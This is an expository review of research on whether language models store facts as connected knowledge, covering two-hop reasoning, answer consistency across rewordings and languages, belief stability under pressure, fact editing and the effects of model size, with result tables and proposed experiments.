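A model with a general ability to combine facts should be able to combine any two facts it knows, whereas a model with learned pairings needs a separate link for each combination. Suppose an experimenter teaches a model that 100 real people each directed an invented film, and the model already knows ten facts about each person. The 100 new facts make 1,000 two-hop questions answerable. A model that can combine facts needs to learn nothing more to answer them, but a model that relies on pairings needs up to 1,000 new links. The experiment with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was a small version of this design, with about 20 new facts in each set and questions about two to four attributes.

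Accuracy should then depend on whether the model knows the facts, not much on what kind of facts they are. The gap between countries and years counts against a fully general ability in the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that they had only pairings. As in the small transformers, a model may be able to reach certain second facts from any starting point and other facts only when it reads the entity's name. To test for this, researchers could teach a model two new facts about the same real director, one only in plain sentences and the other also in two-hop examples about a few films. They would then ask about both facts using films not in the examples. A general ability should work for both facts, while the ability that Zhang and colleagues found should work only for the second.

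Correct answers wouldn't rule out direct links from the film to each answer, so the researchers would also have to intervene in the model's processing. While the model processes each question about one film, they could replace its internal representation of the director with that of another director. Its answers to all ten questions should switch to the second director's birthplace, birth year and so on if it combines facts, but stay the same if it uses direct links.

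## Whether answers that change with wording show missing knowledge

A reworded question asks for one fact in its original direction, so a wrong answer can't be due to a missing reversed link or a missing second fact. Suppose a model answers "Which film did Mara Ellison direct?" with *The Salt Road*, but gives another title when asked "What picture did Mara Ellison make as director?" Either the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it when given the second wording, or it has only learned to answer the first wording.

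### What accuracy hides

Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in one fixed wording. Two wordings can have equal accuracy even if the model gets different questions right under each. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies and $b$ is the share of questions it gets right under both, the share it gets right under only one is

$$d = a_1 + a_2 - 2b$$

A model can score 70% on each of two wordings whether its correctness never changes between them or changes on most questions. If it gets the same questions right both times, $b$ is 70% and $d$ is 0%. If success on one wording is independent of success on the other, $b$ is 49% and $d$ is 42%. The lowest possible $b$ is 40%, because two sets that each cover 70% of the questions must share at least that much, and $d$ is then 60%.

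Measuring consistency means comparing answers question by question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, cite an early systematic test by Elazar and colleagues (2021), which showed that the language models of the time often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently. Their own study uses several measures:

- The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across the rewordings.
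- *Reliable capability* is the share of questions the model gets right under every wording.
- *Maximum capability* is the share it gets right under at least one.

A low mismatch rate does not by itself show that a model knows the answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of only 2.6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, because it declined to answer almost all of them. The grades can also hide inconsistency, because an answer to a factual question is marked only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that gives a different wrong answer to each wording therefore counts as perfectly consistent.

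### Thirteen models on reworded questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and the researchers discarded any rewordings that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the question set. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

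Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but many individual answers changed. On 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when each question was given its most common grade across rewordings. But the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions. The published rates imply that rewording lost the model 22 correct answers and gained it 22 others. The remaining 45 mismatches were changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which are weak evidence of whether the model knew the right one.

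The highest rate in the main results, 23.3%, came from an even smaller model on maths problems. Stronger models wavered less on most question sets, though their factual answers still depended on wording:

| Model and question set | Right in original wording | Right in every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% | 19.1% |
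| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 40.2% | 16.4% |

The share of facts that a model gets right in every wording depends partly on how many wordings are tested. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of eight wordings correctly would get all eight right only 66% of the time.

Maximum capability, by contrast, can overstate what a model knows. In some cases, models got about 30% more of the questions right under at least one wording than under the original. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge that the original wording didn't bring out, since a random guess among thousands of cities would almost never be right. But models don't guess at random. A model that doesn't know where a British director was born may say London, and each new wording gives it another chance to guess correctly. A fairer estimate would subtract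 the success rate on rewordings with the director's name removed, much as Yang and colleagues did to catch guesses on two-hop questions.

The researchers also had seven models reword each question before answering it. Six then gave more correct answers on part of SimpleQA, while GPT-4o got worse. The six also declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it was mostly guessing more. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of recovered knowledge, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers only from 50.0% to 50.2%.

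These rewordings were ordinary, whereas Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. They used only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, one such rewording made GPT-5 fail 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so for 26.0% of the questions. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-3B, the model used for feedback during training, were 40.1% and 86.7%.

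These figures probably overstate how often a model fails to recall a fact it knows when a question is reworded. Some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses. Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning, because another language model checked them for this and the training rewarded any that passed the check and produced an error, even if the check was wrong. Even so, GPT-5's failures are notable because the rewordings were optimised against a much weaker model.

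### Questions around a belief

A model might answer every wording of a question correctly and still be easily led to change its answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with a question about the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered "Marcelo Viana", but switched to Jacob Palis after reading other agents agree on that name. In a pilot study of 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, interfering text reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

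Xu and colleagues suggest that a belief is more robust if the model also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight related questions, covering things such as what the fact presupposes or implies. They then scored the belief as

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the same for the related questions. The second factor is a geometric mean, which penalises gaps more than an ordinary average does. If a model always knows who directed *The Salt Road* and answers four related questions correctly 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, its score is 0.52, although the average for the related questions is 0.70.

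They then put the models under two kinds of pressure. In one, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a plausible wrong answer. In the other, the distracting material came from sources of varying authority. Among facts that each model had at first answered correctly in every attempt, those with low scores were less stable:

| Model | Accuracy lost to peers: lowest 35% of scores | Highest 35% | Accuracy lost to sources: lowest 35% | Highest 35% |
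|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 62% for low-scoring facts and 81% for high-scoring ones. A single agent that gave the right answer made the model noticeably more accurate in both groups. Asking the models to reconsider their answers helped in nearly every test, but having them write out their reasoning before the first answer sometimes made the models do worse.

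The score predicts stability, but it doesn't directly measure integration. A model that stored each neighbouring fact separately would get a perfect score even if none of them affected the others. Facts about well-known people are also likely to have well-known neighbours, and a fact may resist pressure just because it appears often in training. To show that the neighbours support a belief, researchers would have to teach a model more of them, without repeating the belief in the new training text, and check that the belief became more stable.

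Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had not known. They first taught it the facts through varied questions and answers, then trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came before the question. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 30.9% after the first step alone. This method can work by teaching a model to disregard nearby text, which makes its answers more stable but not necessarily better connected. A model trained this way might also be slower to accept a true correction.

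### Facts that need the right passage

A model may have a fact stored in its weights even if it misses that fact under every plain wording, so Calderon and colleagues test storage separately from recall. For example, a model may fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), yet correctly complete the Wikipedia sentence about it when given the preceding text, typically about 100 words. In their study, over 70% of GPT-5.2's failures were of this kind, and the share was larger for stronger models.

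A topic's fame affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a 5-point gap, compared with 21 points for recall. A researcher who looked only at the model's wrong answers would probably conclude that it had never learned many of the obscure facts.

Howe and Wingate describe facts that frontier models can recite in an encyclopedia-like passage but miss when asked as questions. The failed questions were asked without the passage. The question form isn't the main obstacle, because the test for whether a model had stored a fact also allowed a question after the passage.

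The passage might help the model recall a fact that other questions can also elicit, or it might be the only cue the model has linked to the answer. The small models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person would have passed a storage test like this one, though they could answer few questions about the same people. A fact can therefore count as "stored" in Calderon and colleagues' sense even if the model has only learned to continue one particular text with the right word.

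Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on rewording, because the tests compared the distributions of scores under the two kinds of phrasing. Those distributions can look alike if rewording turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, as happened with Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. The result shows that neither style is harder overall, but the models may still have answered the two versions of a question differently.

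### Facts known in one language

A translation changes the wording more than a paraphrase does, often including the spelling of names. German film fans may know that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but few texts in other languages mention it. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts like this in articles that existed in only one of 12 languages' Wikipedias. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, and human annotators checked the results.

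They report two scores. The *overall* score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the language of the question. The *transfer* score counts only facts that the model can give in the article's language, which separates a failure to transfer a fact from a failure to learn it:

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
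| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Dividing the first score by the second shows that Gemini 2.0 Pro knew roughly 64% of the facts in the original language. It failed to give about a third of those when asked in another language. These models are old, and the percentages don't describe current ones.

Facts transferred much more easily between languages that share a script. In Gemini 2.0 Pro, the transfer rate ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian. Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet, so a name like Tobias Meister looks the same in both. This suggests that a name's spelling helps the model recall a fact, though languages with a common script may also share more text and vocabulary.

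Goldman and colleagues tried to make the facts easier to reach by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific help:

| Added to the question | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the article's language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The article's title in its own language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage in its own language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

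When given the passage, the model could nearly always answer across languages, so translation itself was not the main difficulty. Testing with the title is more informative, because the title gives the model a cue but usually not the answer. The model recovered some facts with this cue, but about a quarter of the facts it knew in the original language still failed to transfer.

The model may have learned some apparently transferred facts directly from Japanese text, since a fact can appear there even if the Japanese Wikipedia has no article about it. This would make the transfer scores too high. Howe and Wingate also cite Ifergan and colleagues (2024), who found that models with about 7 billion weights knew over three times as many facts in at least one language as they knew in the average language.

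### One badly indexed fact or several links

All these failures have two plausible explanations. The model may have a single record of the fact, which some questions don't reach, as a library may own a book but list it under the wrong heading. Or it may have no single record, only several links from particular cues to the answer, and fail when none of those links matches the question's wording.

The recoveries described so far don't show whether a model stores a fact as one record or as links that work only from particular text. Written reasoning helps far more with facts that pass Calderon and colleagues' storage test, which is good evidence that the weights hold something relevant. But the reasoning might lead to a single record, or it might recreate enough of the original passage to trigger a link that works only from that passage. A title in another language could help in either way.

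Editing facts in a model gives more useful evidence, because correcting a single record should correct every answer that depends on it. Meng and colleagues' edits carried over to nearly all rewordings, which suggests that ordinary paraphrases in one language draw on a shared record. Qin and colleagues' edits mostly failed to carry over between English and Chinese, which would be expected if the model had separate links for each language.

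The better explanation may therefore depend on how different the questions are. Two English questions that both name Mara Ellison probably draw on much of the same stored information, so failing one is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. An English question and a Japanese one may share much less. The same could be true of two formats in one language, since Howe and Wingate's small models could answer questions about people whose biographies they couldn't complete. But these edits were made to small, old models, and a failed edit may have missed a record that the questions share.

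### Correcting the fact in one language

An experiment could separate the two explanations if researchers could tell when the correction itself was at fault. They could train two copies of a bilingual model on invented facts. The first copy's training data would state each fact, such as that Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*, only in English. The second copy's data would state it in English and, in separate documents, in Japanese. The researchers would keep only the facts that both copies could give in both languages.

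They would then train both copies on varied English documents in which Jonas Veld directed the film, and ask about the director in Japanese. The first copy is the control. It never read the fact in Japanese, so its Japanese answer must come from what it learned in English. If that answer doesn't change to Veld, the correction is too narrow to test anything. If it does change, the second copy's answer is informative:

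| Second copy's answer in Japanese | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Jonas Veld | The two languages share a record |
| Mara Ellison | The Japanese documents created a link of their own |

The same design would work for two formats in one language, such as biographies and questions. Researchers could also extend it to facts that a model recalls only with help. They would correct such a fact through plain sentences, without using the original passage, and then let the model reason before answering a question that it used to miss. If the model had stored the fact only once and failed to retrieve it for that question, it should now give the corrected answer after reasoning. If it gives the old answer after reasoning but the new one to direct questions, it has kept both, and which one it gives depends on the wording.

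## Whether larger models have more connected knowledge

GPT-4.1 changes its answers less often than GPT-4o when someone rewords a question, and GPT-5 can answer most reversed questions about facts it has stored. These results suggest that facts become better connected as models grow, but developers change other things along with size from one generation to the next. They also use more text and more varied text, alter the training method, and have newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A new training method can improve answers without improving the links between facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues, for example, got a small model to answer more reversed questions, though it still seemed to store the two directions separately.

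The training text is the hardest of these to separate from size. Suppose a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate links, and learns to get from *The Salt Road* to Mara Ellison only if at least one training sentence names the film first. If a share $q$ of all sentences about films and their directors do so, and $n$ sentences cover this film, the chance that at least one of them names it first is

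$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, the chance is 40% for a film with 10 sentences and over 99% for a film with 100. Ten times as much text could therefore raise accuracy on reversed questions from 40% to over 99%, even though the model never infers one direction from the other. More text also contains more rewordings and translations of each fact, and more sentences that directly answer two-hop questions.

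Comparing sizes within one family of models reduces differences in training text, because developers usually train the members of a family on similar text. But a larger model retains more of its training text, so it may do better on questions that link facts only because it has learned more of the individual facts.

### Two-hop questions within one family

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tried to allow for this with models from the GPT-3 family. They asked questions about celebrities and encyclopedic topics that each required two facts, and measured how often a model failed although it knew both. They called this the *compositionality gap*:

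$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer right} \mid \text{both single answers right})$$

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on single facts improved faster with model size than performance on combinations of facts, so the gap between the two did not narrow.

A flat gap can hide progress, however, because a larger model can recall more pairs of facts, and the extra pairs are probably more obscure. Suppose a small model can recall both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly. A larger model answers 90 of those correctly, but it can also recall both facts for 100 harder questions and answers only 30 of them correctly. Both models have a gap of 40%. A fairer comparison would use only questions for which every model can recall both facts.

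Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they read the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether it favoured Stevie Wonder's name more than when they changed the song or the relation. For the second, they nudged the hidden state further towards his name and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% on each check. At the best layer, the models passed this often:

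| Check | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The larger models were better at identifying whom the question was about, but no better at using that to find the mother. On the second step, the number of question types with a pass rate above 80% fell from 10 to 5, out of 52. This fits the later finding that a model's upper layers may never have learned to look up the second fact. But the test of the second step counts only how often a nudge helps, not how much, so it would miss a larger model that used the singer's identity more strongly in the same share of prompts. Yang and colleagues also tested one layer at a time, and say their results may underestimate the models' ability.

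In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) did find that the gap narrows with model size in newer families. It fell from 72% to 39% between the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and from 74% to 49% between the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one.

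These figures average four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two concern facts: the birth year of a book's author, and the capital of the country a park is in. The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts contained ten worked examples instead of a question in words, so any advantage of larger models may come partly from being better at working out what the task was.

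A narrower gap also doesn't show that the model is combining facts more often. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, Khandelwal and Pavlick could usually read the antonym from the hidden states before the Spanish word appeared. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director there. Their method may have missed it, or the model may have linked the film directly to the year. Larger models could have more of these direct links.

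In the same tests, the gap was smaller when models reasoned before answering. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Comparing an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it could easily make this difference look like an effect of size.

Larger models don't always do better, even with controlled training data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models on artificial networks of facts, then tested them on missing facts that followed from hidden rules. Larger models could match the best results, but smaller models could also reach them, and the larger ones sometimes overfitted during long training.

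### Stories split across documents

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could combine sentences they had learned separately. They generated 1,800 short stories. In one, Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing on Saturday. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into 6,800 single sentences, each with a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". Both copies then wrote out the story from memory before answering questions such as "How many times did Tom go fishing?"

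The models came from three families, T5, Flan-T5 and OPT, with OPT ranging from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The copies trained on separate sentences did far worse at every size, mainly because they failed to write out the story correctly. When they did recall it, they reasoned about it at least as well as the other copies. The models had trouble gathering the right sentences for a new question, but they seem to have stored the sentences well, since on the training set no model made errors in more than 0.2% of the sentences it recalled.

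Larger models generally recalled more stories and made up fewer sentences, both with whole stories and with separate sentences. Prato and colleagues therefore call the effect of size inconclusive. Accuracy would have to rise much faster with separate sentences than with whole stories to show that size helps a model connect separate documents. The rise is harder to interpret because an answer counted only if it matched the target exactly. If a model recalls each sentence correctly with an independent probability $p$, it gets a four-sentence story right with probability $p^4$. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that from 13% to 66%, with no change in how the sentences are connected.

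The researchers extrapolate that a model trained on separate sentences would need 172 billion weights to match an 80-million-weight model trained on whole stories. This assumes that improvement continues at the same pace, which they lacked the computing power to check. They also warn that tests of very large models have the problem described above. A varied training corpus may state most of the connections within single documents, so the model never has to make them itself.

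### Recent models answering at once

Models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

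| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question for Claude and Gemini, which gave the models more computation but no more information. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to force it to answer immediately, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went unnoticed.

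The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the table shows progress over time rather than an effect of size. The progress isn't steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Some of the progress may come from better recall. When Greenblatt used facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Opus 4.5 could also chain three facts perfectly when it had tables of the possible facts in its context and the problem was repeated. That task needs only text matching, but the result shows that the number of steps alone didn't cause the model's failures.

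A more recent comparison, by Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found an even larger jump between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one question, the model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with longer descriptions:

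| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning in any of the 540 attempts each model made. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. Many of the questions were new, which makes memorised answers unlikely, but 24 hand-written prompts can't give a reliable estimate of the difference.

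The two models may also differ in design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers claims that Astra is a looped transformer. Subramani suspects that repeated passes through the same layers give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. In small transformers, looping did fix the failure to use a fact as the second step. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka cautions that the original report may be based on a misunderstanding of the technique, and adds that a bigger ordinary model also does more hidden computation. Astra's lead could therefore come from its size, design, training or all three.

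### Sharing between languages

If larger models store more of their facts in a form shared across languages, they should give the same answer in different languages more often. The evidence is mixed. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found that a fivefold increase in the size of BLOOM, an early multilingual model, improved consistency by only 2%. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) also reports limited gains from size. But in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), consistency rose from 0.35 in the Gemma model with 1 billion weights to 0.64 in the one with 12 billion.

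Better recall alone could produce a rise like Gemma's. A model that independently gets 59% of facts right in each of two languages will get 35% right in both. At 80% in each, it will get 64% right in both, even if it stores every fact separately for each language.

*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or harms a model's performance in another. Larger models benefited slightly more from languages that helped each other and were harmed much less by those that interfered. The first result suggests more sharing between languages, but the second could mean only that a larger model has room for both. Languages may compete for capacity in small models, as biographies and questions did.

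Studies of hidden states give mixed results on whether larger models share more between languages. According to *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), larger models tend to process each language in a separate region, while smaller ones rely more on a shared region. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which traced how models make verbs agree with their subjects, found that similarity between languages rose with size in some model families but levelled off or barely changed in others.

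Similar hidden states would not prove that a model has a shared record. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. Sentences with the same meaning had partly similar representations across these models, and the similarity increased with the amount of training text. The models shared no weights, so correcting a fact in one could not have changed the others.

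### Teaching the same facts to models of different sizes

No controlled comparison on reversed and reworded questions seems to include the largest current models. GPT-3 models trained on facts about invented celebrities, stated in one order, failed on reversals at every size from 350 million to 175 billion weights, but those models are old. The largest of the six sizes Howe and Wingate tested is about 1 billion weights. Calderon and colleagues tested much stronger models, but on facts from Wikipedia that may have appeared in many forms in the models' training data.

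A better experiment would use models that differ only in size, trained on the same text. Researchers would mix documents about invented films into the last part of that training, with each film's director and the director's birthplace in separate documents. Some facts would appear in one wording and others in 30, but always in the same order and language. The researchers would then ask reversed, reworded, translated and two-hop questions. Finally, they would correct each film's director and ask again where the director was born. The models would answer immediately the first time and with written reasoning the second.

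Balesni and colleagues partly tested this by teaching the same chains of invented facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Neither model could combine two of the facts without writing out the steps. But the models differ in far more than size, and the study tested only one kind of link between facts.

The hardest part is ensuring that the models have stored the facts equally well. The researchers could train each model until it assigned the same average probability, say 95%, to the right answers in the original wording. Smaller models would need more passes through the documents, which might make their recall depend more on that wording. A second version could give every model the same number of passes, then compare only facts that all of them recalled equally well. For two-hop questions, both facts would have to meet this condition. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two models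 would take roughly 1,600 facts if accuracy is near 50%, though fewer might be enough because every model learns the same facts.

With storage held equal, the results for questions answered immediately would separate the effects of size and text:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Larger models do better even on facts taught in one wording | Size itself improves the links |
| Thirty wordings help equally at every size, and size makes no difference | Varied text improves the links |
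| Thirty wordings help larger models more | Larger models make better use of varied text |

Increasing a model's size might help with some kinds of question but not others. For example, larger models might be better at combining two facts, because they have more layers in which to look up the second, but still be unable to reverse a fact they had read in only one order.
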